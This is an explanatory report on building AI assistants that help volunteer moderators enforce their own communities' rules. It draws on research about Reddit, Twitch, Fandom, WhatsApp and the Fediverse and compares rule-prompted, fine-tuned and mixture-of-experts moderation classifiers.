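# Building AI that helps volunteer moderators enforce their own communities' rules

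## How volunteer-run communities make and enforce their rules

In community-governed moderation, each online community sets and enforces its own rules beneath the general rules of its host platform. Moderators are volunteers who can remove content, ban members and usually write the rules in one community. Most of the research has been on Reddit, a discussion site made up of topical communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Discord, Twitch, Facebook Groups and Wikipedia also depend on volunteers, but have different tools and traditions. For years the software that helped these volunteers did little more than match words. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that learn from text, can now also automate some of the interpretation by judging whether a comment breaks a rule.

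The comment "He looks like he lost a fight with his own haircut" would be mild in r/RoastMe, where people post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to insult them. In r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, moderators would delete it if it appeared under a question about a seventeenth-century portrait. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher and r/AskHistorians moderator, explains in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026) that the team removes anything that isn't an in-depth answer, including jokes and bare links.

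The wording of the comment doesn't determine which treatment is right. Before working on accuracy, anyone who builds an AI assistant for moderators has to decide whether it should follow the company's policy, the community's written rules, the moderators' habits or the members' tastes when these differ. They can conflict even within one community.

### Who has authority over a comment

Law takes precedence over a community's own rules, so no local rule protects a post against a valid copyright notice. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit received 66,221 copyright notices in the first half of 2026. The notices covered 465,803 items, and Reddit removed 258,855 of them. It also banned 118 communities for repeated infringement. Someone still has to judge whether each notice is valid. Reddit rejected 30% of them outright, in some cases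 because the post made fair use of the work.

The next set of rules is platform-wide policy, which a company applies to every community it hosts. In a report to the state of California, Reddit (2024) says its employees enforce this policy using automated detection, human review and user reports. Some violations bring an immediate permanent ban. For others, a member may get a warning, then a three-day suspension, then a seven-day suspension, before losing the account.

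Moderators may add local rules, which apply only in one community, if these do not conflict with the company's own rules. The company reserves the right to overturn any moderator's decision and to remove any moderator "for any reason or no reason". Day to day, however, moderators do most of the moderation inside communities without the company's involvement.

Written rules never cover everything a community expects. Communities also have norms, which are shared expectations about behaviour that may or may not appear on a rules page. A moderator can remove a newcomer's comment for breaking a norm that the newcomer had no way to look up.

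Members also have some power, through reports and votes. According to Reddit's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to US regulators, every post and comment starts with one upvote, and later votes determine how prominently it appears. Votes can conflict with local rules. Gilbert points out that voting favours early comments, which have longer to collect votes, while a good historical answer takes time to write. The r/AskHistorians team removes quick replies partly to counter this effect. A model that inferred the community's standards from its upvotes would therefore learn to approve replies that the moderators remove.

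Centrally run moderation has fewer layers. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, contrast Reddit with Facebook and TikTok, which rely mainly on large-scale automated flagging and contracted professionals to enforce one standard everywhere. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, observe that paid moderators do much the same things as volunteers but follow the platform's guidelines and have less independence. A designer working for a central platform can aim for one classifier that decides whether the haircut joke is harassment, but on Reddit either decision would be wrong in some communities.

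### The path of a reported comment

Suppose the joke lands in r/AskHistorians. It normally appears at once and stays up until something brings it to a moderator's notice. A moderator may simply come across it while reading, but in a large community nobody reads everything. Reddit therefore gives members a report button, and it gives moderators AutoModerator, a rule-based tool that they configure to flag or remove content matching set words, patterns or account traits. An invented rule might look like this:

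```
type: comment
body (includes-word): ["idiot", "moron", "clown"]
action: filter
action_reason: "Possible personal attack"
```

The first line limits the rule to comments. The second has AutoModerator look for any of three whole words. If it finds one, the third line takes the comment down and holds it for a moderator to check, and the last line attaches a note with the reason. If the moderators wrote "remove" instead of "filter", the comment would disappear without anyone checking it.

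The haircut joke contains none of the three words, so this rule misses it. The same rule would catch a careful answer about the history of intelligence testing, because psychologists once used "idiot" and "moron" as diagnostic categories. Adding words to the list reduces the misses but catches more legitimate posts. No word list can distinguish using an insult from discussing one, because the difference depends on context. LLMs are attractive here mainly because they can take that context into account. Reddit's optional Rules Hub now uses AI to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a local rule, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026).

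So a member has to report the joke. The report puts it in the review queue, which lists items awaiting a moderator's decision, including those that AutoModerator and Reddit's own spam detection have caught. A moderator can then approve the comment, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the thread against further replies.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 moderators, who together moderate more than 400 communities, about how they use this queue. Some clear it like a daily checklist. Others start with the most urgent or severe items, put reports from people ahead of automatic flags, or look for signs of wider trouble. Reddit has added panels that show the surrounding discussion and the author's record in the community, yet most respondents still regularly leave the queue to check the conversation, the author's history or what colleagues have already done about the item. Because the respondents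 chose to take part, the survey is a poor guide to how common each habit is. It does show that many moderators find the queue displays too little information for them to make a decision, and a model that sees only the text of the comment has even less.

If the moderator removes the joke, other readers see a placeholder where the text was. Because of this, Chandrasekharan and Eric Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, had to save comments as people posted them and check 24 hours later which had disappeared. The moderator may also send the author a removal reason, a short explanation that ideally names the rule. A private log records who acted, when, on what and with which type of action. Li and colleagues note that the log leaves out moderators' deliberations and their replies to members, so anyone who trains a model on these logs gets decisions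 without most of the reasoning.

A commenter who objects to a removal can write to the moderators through modmail, a community's shared inbox. This is the only ordinary appeal, and the team that removed the comment decides it. Reddit may step in but accepts no obligation to do so. Copyright removals have a more formal appeal process, which uses counter-notices. Van der Sar reports that in the first half of 2026, Reddit received 688 counter-notices, found 221 of them valid and restored 599 items.

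Appeals repair only part of the damage from wrongful bans, even in communities that take them seriously. r/AskHistorians lets people appeal when moderators suspect them of posting AI-generated text, and Gilbert concedes that the team has sometimes banned real people they believed were bots. Some of the people wrongly flagged left the community despite the appeals system.

### How much work this is

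Reddit had more than 100,000 active communities at the end of 2024, over 500 of them with at least a million subscribers. That December, its users created an average of 1.2 million posts and 9.7 million comments a day. Deccan Herald's *Reddit's biggest risk is its reliance on unpredictable users* cites the company's stock-market filing, which gives a figure of 60,000 daily active moderators for December 2023. Although the figures are a year apart, together they suggest about 180 new posts and comments per active moderator per day. Most need no attention, but moderators or their tools have to find the ones that do.

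Li and colleagues produced the best estimate of what the labour is worth, using private moderation logs from 126 communities. Because the logs record only when each action ended, the researchers measured the gaps between consecutive actions and treated any gap of more than 60 seconds as a break. They used public signs of activity, such as how often a moderator posts comments with an official badge, to extrapolate from 378 moderators in the sample to the 21,522 they counted as active across Reddit in 2020. They estimated that these moderators together worked 466 hours a day. At $20 an hour, the median rate that US-based content moderators advertised on the freelance marketplace UpWork, a year of that work is worth $3.4 million, or about 3% of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

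The dollar figure depends heavily on the wage used. It falls to $1 million at the median rate for moderators in the Philippines and rises to $4.4 million at the US mean. The hours are a lower bound because they leave out modmail, debates on Discord or Slack, bot building and all work in private communities. The sample is also skewed, because most of the 126 communities had already chosen to publish their logs, and 36 of the 400 others that the researchers picked at random and invited agreed. The difference between 21,522 moderators in 2020 and 60,000 in 2023 does not measure growth, since the earlier count includes only people who posted at least one badged comment in a three-month window.

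How the work is distributed may matter more to a tool builder than its price. The median moderator in the logs spent 10 seconds a day on recorded actions. The busiest tenth each spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day and together did 68% of the work. A tool that speeds up the queue mostly helps that small group, and a model trained on past removals mostly learns that group's judgement.

### What communities share

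Fiesler and colleagues (2018) studied Reddit's written rules. According to Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's summary, they found that the same categories of rule appear across communities, but each community adapts the rules to its own focus. For example, two communities can both forbid off-topic posts but define "off-topic" differently.

The rules moderators enforce may differ from the ones they write down, and removals are the best evidence of what they enforce. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) studied 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 large Reddit communities over ten months, and identified norms at three scales. Macro norms hold across most of Reddit, meso norms are common to certain groups of communities, and micro norms belong to individual, relatively unusual communities.

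To find the macro norms, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert trained a separate classifier for each of the 100 communities, using comments its moderators had removed and an equal number they had left up. Each classifier was then run on the removed comments from all 100 communities to predict whether its own community's moderators would have removed them too. If at least 85 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal, the comment counted as a macro violation. A topic model sorted these comments into ten clusters, and three people read examples from each cluster to work out what norm the comments had broken.

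This produced eight macro norms. Moderators remove racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, pornographic links, and name-calling or telling people they are too sensitive. They also remove verbal attacks on Reddit or on particular communities, and abuse and criticism of moderators. The eighth norm covers opposing political views about Donald Trump, which means that some communities remove comments in his favour and others remove comments against him. If a model learned this as a site-wide rule about a topic, it could not predict which side's comments a given community would remove.

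The agreement is among classifiers that imitate moderators and may make errors, and the moderators never saw each other's cases. The data are also old (May 2016 to March 2017), exclude communities that do not mainly use English, and cover only the 100 communities with the most removals, out of more than 41,000 in the original collection. Small communities, where micro norms might matter most, are barely represented. Still, the finding gives a new community a sensible set of defaults, which is one use Chandrasekharan and Gilbert propose for it. Communities must be able to switch these defaults off, because a ban on personal attacks, for example, would defeat the purpose of r/RoastMe.

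### Why local rule-making might work

The usual theoretical case for letting communities govern themselves comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation water. *Governing the Commons* (1990) showed that users had often run such resources successfully for generations, although many economists had expected them to collapse unless the state or a private owner took charge. Ostrom found that in the arrangements that lasted, the rules fitted local conditions, and the people who watched for violations were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties were light for a first offence and heavier for later ones, and members had easy, local ways to settle disputes.

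Parts of this carry over well to Reddit. Local rules fit local purposes almost by definition, and messaging the moderators through modmail is free. Communities also have a scarce resource to protect, if one counts readers' attention. In Gilbert's account of r/AskHistorians, fast and shallow replies use up the space and votes that slow answers need, much as one herder's extra animals use up the grass.

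*Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023), a study of how Reddit's rules affect discussion, found that more emphasis on restricting what content is allowed led to more interaction among users, which surprised the researchers. Such effects are hard to isolate because communities differ in many ways besides their rules and often change those rules in response to events.

The analogy is weakest on accountability. Reddit's members do not elect their moderators. Whoever founds a community starts out in charge of it and can appoint others. English Wikipedia is closer to Ostrom's model, since its editors choose administrators through a public process. Moderators nearly everywhere on Reddit also remove criticism of moderators, whereas an irrigator who thought the water guard unfair could raise it with the neighbours. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert describe the removed criticism as mostly complaints about moderators'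 actions, such as removals or a lack of transparency.

Reddit's members can instead leave easily, or found a rival community the same afternoon, an option that farmers who share a river don't have. This puts some pressure on bad moderators, though the old community keeps its name, its archive and most of its audience. It also means that those who stay are partly the people who could accept the rules, so their lack of complaint is weak evidence that the rules are fair.

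## Finding out what a community's rules mean in practice

A builder will start with the community's rules page, which leaves out much of what the moderators do. *Identity, Legitimacy, and Voice* (Kiene, 2024) quotes a moderator of a subreddit with the rule "Don't be a jerk". The moderator sometimes leaves a rude comment for members to vote down and sometimes deletes one at once as too "egregious". A model given only the rule's text can't tell which comments to leave and which to delete. The builder has to learn the rest of the standard from the moderators themselves, their private notes and their past decisions.

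### Why communities write rules

Some of the gaps exist because communities also write rules for reasons other than enforcement. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2026), Kiene, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 40 leaders of 34 communities. Nine leaders came from subreddits, 14 from wikis on Fandom (which hosts fan-written encyclopedias), and 17 from the Fediverse (a network of independently run servers that exchange posts). Kiene's 2024 dissertation draws on the same interviews. The researchers chose communities with similar rules to find out whether similar rules come from similar problems.

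Few of the founders studied had a set of rules in mind when they started. Researchers identified seven processes by which communities develop their rules. Founders search for templates, copy another community's rules and customise them. Later, the community runs into problems that the rules don't handle, and its leaders realise that something has to change, deliberate and decide.

Many rules have a practical purpose, such as keeping out spam and harassment. But leaders also use rules to show outsiders what kind of community they run. On the Fediverse, an administrator can block an entire server, so administrators want to look responsible to one another. Several copied their rules from mastodon.social, a large server run by the creator of Mastodon, the most widely used Fediverse software. Some took another server's whole list and never changed it.

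Leaders on Reddit and Fandom worried more about newcomers mistaking their community for a similar one than about looking legitimate. One moderator runs two question-and-answer subreddits, a rigorous one and a casual one, and uses the rules to keep them distinct. Another requires posts to be relevant to IT professionals because newcomers kept asking for help with their computers. The moderator sends those people to an offshoot subreddit.

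So a builder can't treat every rule as an instruction to remove whatever matches it. If an administrator copied a harassment rule from a larger server to reassure other administrators, its wording is weak evidence of what that administrator counts as harassment. The IT rule serves partly to direct people elsewhere, so a good assistant would answer a stray troubleshooting question with a link to the other subreddit. Other rules are vague by design. One Fediverse administrator, a lawyer, told Kiene that the server's definition of harassment was "squishy" so that the team could decide how much tolerance to show people who got it wrong. A builder who replaced it with a precise definition would take away that discretion.

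This evidence comes from interviews in which leaders described their own motives, and only from communities that still existed at the time. Kiene and colleagues give no counts, so the interviews show that rules have these other uses but not how common those uses are.

### How moderators read a rule

When a comment might break a rule, moderators consider much besides its wording. Kiene's interviews contain several examples. On one Fandom wiki, members get a warning for applying an ableist slur to an idea but usually get a ban for aiming it at a person. A subreddit moderator read the message history of a member whom others had reported for a stream of wild posts, and learned that the member was going through a divorce and had relapsed into addiction. The moderator imposed a one-day timeout and sent a sympathetic private message. In another subreddit, moderators leave up a post that technically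 breaks the rules if it already has something like 500 upvotes and 900 comments, largely to avoid a row, which has little to do with what the rule means.

Moderators also sometimes decide first and find the rule afterwards. The sole administrator of one Fediverse server wanted to stop a member who was answering posts about abortion funds by calling abortion murder. The code of conduct didn't mention abortion. After rereading it, the administrator concluded that denying women the choice was a form of discrimination, which the code did forbid, and suspended the member. This is a problem for training AI on removal reasons, because the rule a moderator cites may not be what prompted the removal.

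The community's purpose also affects how moderators read its rules. The founder of r/AskHistorians preferred a hands-off approach, and the subreddit became strict only after growth brought in Holocaust denial and similar myths, which members upvoted. Gilbert (2020) found in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project* that people often interpret its visible moderation as censorship, while its moderators use the subreddit to do public history.

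*Towards Intersectional Moderation* (Gilbert, 2023) describes how that team makes decisions, based on 14 months of fieldwork. Moderators act alone to remove answers that clearly break the rules, but they discuss borderline answers with colleagues, especially if the author has "flair", a label the team gives to members who have demonstrated expertise. Sometimes they decide that a pointed follow-up question would do more good than removing the answer.

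One such discussion ran into a second day. A member had asked about university life in a particular period, and a flaired expert answered using evidence from a later one. A moderator whom Gilbert calls Becca, who specialised in the period, said the answer was wrong and asked for its removal. The others went along with this. Another expert then gave a similar answer, and after some discussion the team decided to remove that too. A few hours later a moderator named Keith asked whether it was significant that two experts had read the question the same way, and the team restored both answers. The next day Becca gave her reasons in detail for the first time. She said she hadn't explained them earlier because she hadn't read the whole answer and had known at once that it should be removed.

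Two other moderators added notes to Gilbert's account. Both thought Becca's standing in the group had made colleagues reluctant to challenge her, and one suspected that some of them were too tired to argue. The other pointed out that the team would have let the answer stand in a different subject, because it is normally somewhat lenient when a writer admits that an answer doesn't address the exact question but covers something closely related.

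That last remark is the most useful part of the episode for a builder because it states an exception that the team applies regularly but that nobody could have worked out from the moderation log. The log would show only that moderators removed the answers and later approved them. r/AskHistorians deliberates more than most communities could, and Gilbert chose the case because it was contentious. Still, if a team this careful had to argue before stating one of its own exceptions, a builder shouldn't expect to find such exceptions on a rules page.

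Moderators may not be able to state such exceptions until they face a case where one applies. In *Practicing Moderation*, Cullen and Kairam (2022) interviewed 18 moderators on the live-streaming site Twitch and described their work using ideas from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn. They were interested in moderators' "knowledge-in-action", the know-how that people show in handling cases but can only partly put into words. This suggests asking moderators about particular comments, because if asked to explain the civility rule in general, they will probably just restate it.

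A Twitch channel may have no written rules. Each channel belongs to a streamer, who appoints the moderators and has the final say. Cai and Wohn (2022) interviewed 40 volunteer Twitch moderators for *Coordination and Collaboration*, and some of them worked without a rulebook. One knew what the streamer expected from years of watching the stream. Another considered whether the viewer would say the same thing to someone's face. Two used their own judgement and assumed the streamer would correct them if they got it wrong. Others borrowed standards from similar channels or from the company that made the game.

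Some Twitch teams have private written guides to handling particular situations and shared lists of people who have caused trouble before, in addition to the rules that viewers see. A builder should ask for these documents early, since they may be far more specific than the public rules. A builder who can't work out a channel's standard can also ask the streamer, which makes Twitch simpler than Reddit in this respect.

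### What past removals reveal

Past decisions can reveal a community's unwritten criteria, but an ordinary classifier trained on removals labels a whole comment without showing which words led to the label. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on fragments of comments. They trained a separate model for each subreddit, using removals from 2016 and 2017 that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected and an equal number of comments that had stayed up.

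Suppose the comment is "You asked a stupid question". The training program cuts out a random run of words, such as "a stupid", and leaves the remainder with a blank in the middle: "You asked [blank] question". The model gives each fragment two scores, one for removal and one for staying up. The program adds the scores of the two fragments and converts the totals into probabilities:

P = softmax(f(t₁) + f(t₂))

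Here t₁ and t₂ are the fragments, f is the model's scoring function, and softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts f until P matches what the moderators did. Since the fragments vary in length and each contributes to the prediction, the model learns to score short phrases as well as long ones. The researchers could then give it a phrase by itself and compute softmax(f(phrase)), an estimate of how likely moderators were to remove a comment containing it.

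They did this for thousands of phrases of up to nine words. Because half of the comments in the data had been removed, a score near 0.5 means the phrase makes little difference.

| Phrase | Average across subreddits | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "Tesla" | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| "fucked up" | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
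| "Trump" | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The word "Russian" was strongly associated with removals in r/politics because members were accusing one another of being Russian spies. "Trump" was close to neutral there, where it was on topic, but almost certain to accompany a removal in r/Games. Swearing mattered much more in r/history than in r/politics.

The researchers also tested how well a model could predict removals from the posted rules. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system catches most removals and raises few false alarms. ChatGPT scored 0.70 on average when given only the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when given the rules. A much smaller model trained on each community's past removals scored 0.81. The rules did help in some communities. In r/fantasyfootball, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the trained model scored 0.82.

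Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognised common violations such as hate speech and spam, and that the posted text didn't reveal how moderators applied the more specific rules. But the comparison has two flaws. When the researchers included the rules in the prompt, they asked whether the text was prohibited; when they left the rules out, they asked whether moderators would delete it. They also collected the rules through Reddit's official API, which supplies a community's current rules, so they were probably judging decisions from 2016 and 2017 by rules from years later. The result is stronger evidence that past decisions contain extra information than it is that written rules are useless.

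The phrases themselves reveal some of that information. In r/fantasyfootball, the phrases "should I use" and "thinking about starting" strongly predicted removal, probably because a posted rule bans individual threads about a member's own team. But the data don't show which thread a comment appeared in, so a model could easily learn to remove the same question from a thread where it was welcome. In r/Games, the names of games and companies predicted removal. The researchers read the comments, found that many criticised game companies, and inferred that the moderators thought such comments added little. An outsider would not have expected this from the posted rules, and the moderators might not endorse the pattern if they saw it.

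### Bias, haste and old rules in the record

The main danger of having a model learn from past decisions is that it will also learn mistakes and habits the team would rather not repeat. Moderators on Reddit often remove criticism of moderators, so Kim and colleagues tested whether their classifiers had learned to flag any mention of moderators. They had AI models write 50 comments that used the word "mod" without blaming anyone. Of 60 subreddit classifiers, 16 flagged all 50 comments.

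Real comments showed a similar pattern. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod". The everyday rate is lower, because half of the dataset was removed comments, while moderators normally remove about 5% of comments. Adjusted for this, 90% becomes roughly a third, which is still more than six times the usual rate. An assistant trained on these decisions would discourage members from asking the moderators polite questions.

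Other biases are harder to spot in a list of phrases. Gilbert cites research on "civility" algorithms that removed posts calling out racism and left the racist posts up. If a team of moderators has made the same mistake, any model trained on its log will learn it.

Haste also affects moderation decisions. Becca asked for a removal before reading the whole answer. A moderator of a very large subreddit told Kiene that the team often bans people for things that might be fine elsewhere, because judging everyone case by case takes too much energy. A model would learn these bans as the community's standard, although the team might well prefer a gentler response if a tool gave it more time.

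Some decisions were right when moderators made them but become misleading examples when the rules change. After a television series ended and activity on its subreddit fell, the moderators debated whether to start allowing memes and fan fiction. If a community starts allowing memes, its removal log will still contain the ones removed under the old rule.

In a busy community, many comments stay up because no moderator ever saw them, so the fact that a comment is still up doesn't show that anyone found it acceptable. An item that a member reported and a moderator then approved is much better evidence.

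### Writing rules with an AI's help

Many groups have neither a rules page nor a usable record of decisions. On WhatsApp, end-to-end encryption keeps both the company and moderation bots from reading group messages, and administrators get little help with making rules. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked 20 administrators in India to write rules for their groups with Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp. Four ran formal groups such as university classes, five ran semi-formal ones such as a neighbourhood association, and eleven ran groups of friends or family. The administrators thought aloud as they worked, then reacted to mock-ups of an AI that could read the group's messages, suggest new rules and warn offenders.

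Most administrators began with a one-sentence prompt, and the chatbot typically returned 12 to 15 formal, generic rules. Some were useful. It suggested that members of a support group for people with albinism, which affects vision, keep audio messages short and speak slowly. The group's administrator had no such rule and liked it because members often sent audio. Another administrator welcomed a rule about responsible emoji use because members had been using emojis to make inappropriate insinuations.

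The drafts also left out rules that the groups already had. The draft for a group that buys beauty products omitted the administrator's purchasing instructions, and the draft for a friends' group omitted a ban on sexual content that its administrator had introduced after an incident. Both administrators forgot to mention these rules, and the chatbot couldn't have known about them otherwise. Such omissions may be easy to miss when a draft is fluent and looks complete.

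The rules people rejected depended on how well the members knew one another. One administrator deleted a rule telling family members to support each other "through thick and thin", which he thought went without saying. Another removed a rule about permanent bans because the members were all good friends, and he expected them to mock him for posting written rules at all. The administrator of a university group instead asked for stricter rules with consequences. The administrator of a neighbourhood group changed a ban on business promotion so that residents could still advertise.

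Administrators who shared the job wanted to discuss the AI's suggestions with their colleagues or the whole group before adopting them. Many also felt they had no right to give an AI access to members' messages without asking. Several were comfortable sharing the group's name and description, from which the AI could already infer something about the group's purpose.

The sample was small, young and educated, and nobody used the rules in a real group during the study. Meta AI ran on Llama 3.2, which is much less capable than current models. A better model would write better rules, but someone would still have to describe the incident that led to the ban on sexual content.

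### A procedure for recording the rules

These studies suggest a way to write down a community's rules as its moderators practise them, although none of them tested the whole procedure.

Developers first need to collect the posted rules with the dates of any changes, the removal reasons and standard replies that moderators send, any private guides, and a sample of past decisions. The sample should include approvals of reported items as well as removals, and draw on as many moderators as possible, not just the busiest few. Developers need the moderation team's agreement before collecting any of this, and also the members' agreement where the messages are private.

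The next step is to compare the moderators' decisions with the written rules. This can reveal rules that nobody enforces, removals that match no rule, and similar comments that were treated differently. The builder should ask the moderators about each one rather than try to resolve it alone, because the same pattern could be a sensible exception, a prejudice or a leftover from an old rule.

Developers can then ask the moderators to decide invented borderline cases. One Fandom leader in Kiene and colleagues' study tests draft rules on "edge cases" to see whether the team could enforce them. It helps to change one detail at a time. In a woodworking community, the first case might be the comment "Only an idiot would glue that joint." The next questions could be whether the answer would change if the author had two earlier warnings, if the person who posted the joint had asked for brutal honesty,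 or if the target was a manufacturer's instructions. An AI model can quickly produce dozens of these variations, often including some that people hadn't considered.

Moderators should each answer, with a sentence of explanation, before they see their colleagues' answers. Otherwise the team may follow its most senior member, as r/AskHistorians seems to have done at first with Becca. When the answers differ, the record should show that the question is open.

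Write down the exceptions next to the rule they qualify. One subreddit team that Kiene interviewed already keeps a shared document of "case rulings", so that moderators treat similar members alike. An entry for the woodworking community might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Posted rule | No personal attacks. |
| Purpose | Beginners can show failed projects without fear of mockery. |
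| Remove | Insults aimed at a member, such as "You're an idiot." |
| Leave up | Harsh criticism of the work, such as "That joint will snap within a week." |
| Exception | Members who ask for brutal honesty may get it, but only about their work. |
| Still open | Insults aimed at manufacturers. A moderator decides each time. |
| Basis | Nine past decisions and 12 invented cases, with the date of the team's agreement. |

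Rules that a team has left vague on purpose also go on the "still open" line. The builder notes there that the vagueness is intentional and that a person will decide.

Finally, the whole team should sign off on the full record, including whoever can change the rules. On Twitch that is the streamer. Fediverse administrators tend to decide alone, Fandom wikis often leave it to a small group, and some subreddits would want to ask their members. This will take volunteers' time. One Fandom team spent three hours on a voice call just cleaning up its rule pages. If the team can't review everything, they should at least review the entries that came only from past decisions. A team may have removed nearly every comment containing the word "mod" without ever having decided to, and the moderators should get to say whether they want an assistant to continue.

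## Giving an AI model one community's rules

Once a team has recorded its rules and exceptions, a builder can train a model on the team's past decisions, or leave the model as it is and send it the rules or similar past cases with each comment. The choice affects how many recorded decisions the team needs, what it pays, and how much work a rule change takes.

Suppose a history forum has a rule that says "Answers must not be speculative." A member asks why a medieval village disappeared, and someone replies:

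Plague probably emptied it. The tithe records stop in 1349, and I'd guess the survivors moved next door, where payments rise a year later.

The moderators of this invented forum would leave the reply up, perhaps after debating the phrase "I'd guess", because they allow cautious inference from evidence that the writer names. The posted rule doesn't mention this exception. A good assistant would pass the reply but flag one that told the same story without evidence. None of the methods below checks whether the tithe records exist, so a convincing fabrication could get past all of them.

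### Learning from many communities' removals

Many communities have too few recorded removals to train a classifier. In 2019, Chandrasekharan, Gilbert and two colleagues built Crossmod, which used moderation decisions from many Reddit communities to help moderators who had little data from their own communities, according to *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026).

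This works best for content that most communities remove, such as slurs and personal attacks. A system like this would probably allow the reply about the village, because it contains nothing that most communities object to. It would allow a made-up answer for the same reason, so allowing the village reply wouldn't show that it could enforce the rule.

In NormVio (2021), Park and colleagues tried to identify what kind of rule a comment broke. Their data included about 20,000 Reddit conversations that ended in a removed comment and 32,000 that didn't, according to *Asking for It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026). Park and colleagues found the removals by looking for moderators who had publicly cited a rule. They sorted the rules into nine broad categories and trained a classifier for each, which took the comment and the community's name as input.

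When Samory and colleagues reran NormVio on the Reddit data, its F1 scores ranged from 0.66 for doxxing (publishing someone's private details) to 0.85 for incivility. The data may over-represent the kinds of violation that moderators choose to explain in public. The categories are also too broad for the history forum. A ban on speculation might fall under "content", which also covers rules about marking spoilers, so a moderator would learn little from a "content" flag.

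### Training a small model for one community

A large community may have enough moderation decisions to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 15 popular subreddits with three small language models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, so it needs much less computing power than retraining the whole model.

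For each subreddit, the researchers took 10,000 comments from 2016 and 2017, half of which moderators had removed. They trained small models on 8,000 of these and tested on the rest. The models received the comment, the one before it and the subreddit's rules. The best small model matched the moderators' decisions on 77.9% of test comments on average, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that had the rules but no extra training.

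Scores varied widely between communities. The small models scored about 91% in r/changemyview, where members invite others to argue them out of an opinion, but only about 60% in r/AskReddit, where guessing would score 50%. The small models caught a larger share of the real violations than the large models did (higher recall), but a smaller share of their flags was correct (lower precision).

The researchers also tested the models on more realistic mixtures of comments from the best and worst subreddits, with 1% to 10% of comments removed. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen removed comment above one that stayed up. With only 1% of comments removed, the best small model averaged 0.79 and GPT-4o averaged 0.70. The small model therefore keeps its advantage outside the balanced test, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a newer large model might narrow the gap.

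The errors in r/changemyview show what fine-tuning can miss. The small models generally flagged too many short comments. One flagged "Very succinctly stated", a reply to a comment of more than 300 words. All three small models also wrongly flagged some comments with links, though at least one large model judged those comments correctly. Some of the models' apparent mistakes were probably mistakes by the moderators. The models flagged jokes about "deltas", the points members award to people who change their minds, and moderators had removed nearly identical jokes in the training data.

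A model fine-tuned on the history forum's decisions might learn that moderators often remove replies containing "I'd guess", and so flag the reply about the village. It could instead learn the unwritten exception, if the data contained enough cautious replies that moderators had checked and left up. The team could not tell directly which the model had learned, and would have to test it on similar comments.

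Few volunteer teams have the data for this. Zhan and colleagues' method needs 4,000 removed comments per community, and a forum that removes 5% of its comments would need 80,000 comments to reach that number. Someone must also train and host the model. In return, the team gets a model that changes only when the team updates it.

### Combining models from several communities

A smaller forum might use models that others have trained. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that combines several small fine-tuned models, called experts. One version has seven experts, each trained on a different subreddit, and the other has five, each trained on a type of violation, such as incivility or spam.

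When a comment arrives, the system first gives each expert a weight. It can do this with a classifier that guesses which subreddit or type of violation the comment most resembles, or by measuring how similar the comment is to each expert's training data. It then takes the experts with the highest weights, and each votes to remove or keep the comment. The votes can be combined by simple majority or by adding up the weights of the experts that voted for removal:

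score = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ... + wₖdₖ

Here w is an expert's weight and d is its vote, which is 1 to remove the comment and 0 to keep it. The system recommends removal if the score is above 0.5.

Suppose the reply about the village goes to a history expert with a weight of 0.55, a science expert with 0.25 and a general-chat expert with 0.20. Only the history expert votes to remove it. The weighted score is 0.55, so the system recommends removal, but under majority voting the reply would stay up by two votes to one. Switching formulas would therefore change the outcome, even with the same rules and experts.

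When a classifier set the weights for the subreddit experts, a single expert had more than half the total weight in 72.7% of cases, enough to determine the result by itself. Majority voting worked better than this weighting for the version that used subreddit experts.

One of the seven subreddits was r/AskHistorians, which bans speculative or anecdotal comments. On its test comments, GPT-4o with no extra training scored an F1 of 0.38. A model fine-tuned for that subreddit alone scored 0.77, and a combination of subreddit experts scored 0.75. So if a community already has its own expert, combining it with others reduces accuracy only slightly.

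On 30 subreddits that the experts hadn't seen, the best combination of subreddit experts scored 0.72, the best combination of violation experts 0.67 and GPT-4o 0.52. These results are less impressive than they look, because half of the test comments were violations, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.67. In one set-up, the violation experts caught 80% of violations with a precision of 0.53, which means they also flagged about 70% of the acceptable comments. GPT-4o caught 38% of violations but flagged only about 8% of the acceptable comments. Moderators with a long review queue might reasonably prefer GPT-4o, despite its lower score.

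Some of the violation experts' training data also mixed unrelated rules. Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o label each removed comment with the rule it broke, then grouped the rules by hand. They put r/AskHistorians' ban on speculation in the same group as r/anime's ban on heavily sexual content, so an expert trained on that group isn't very specialized in speculation.

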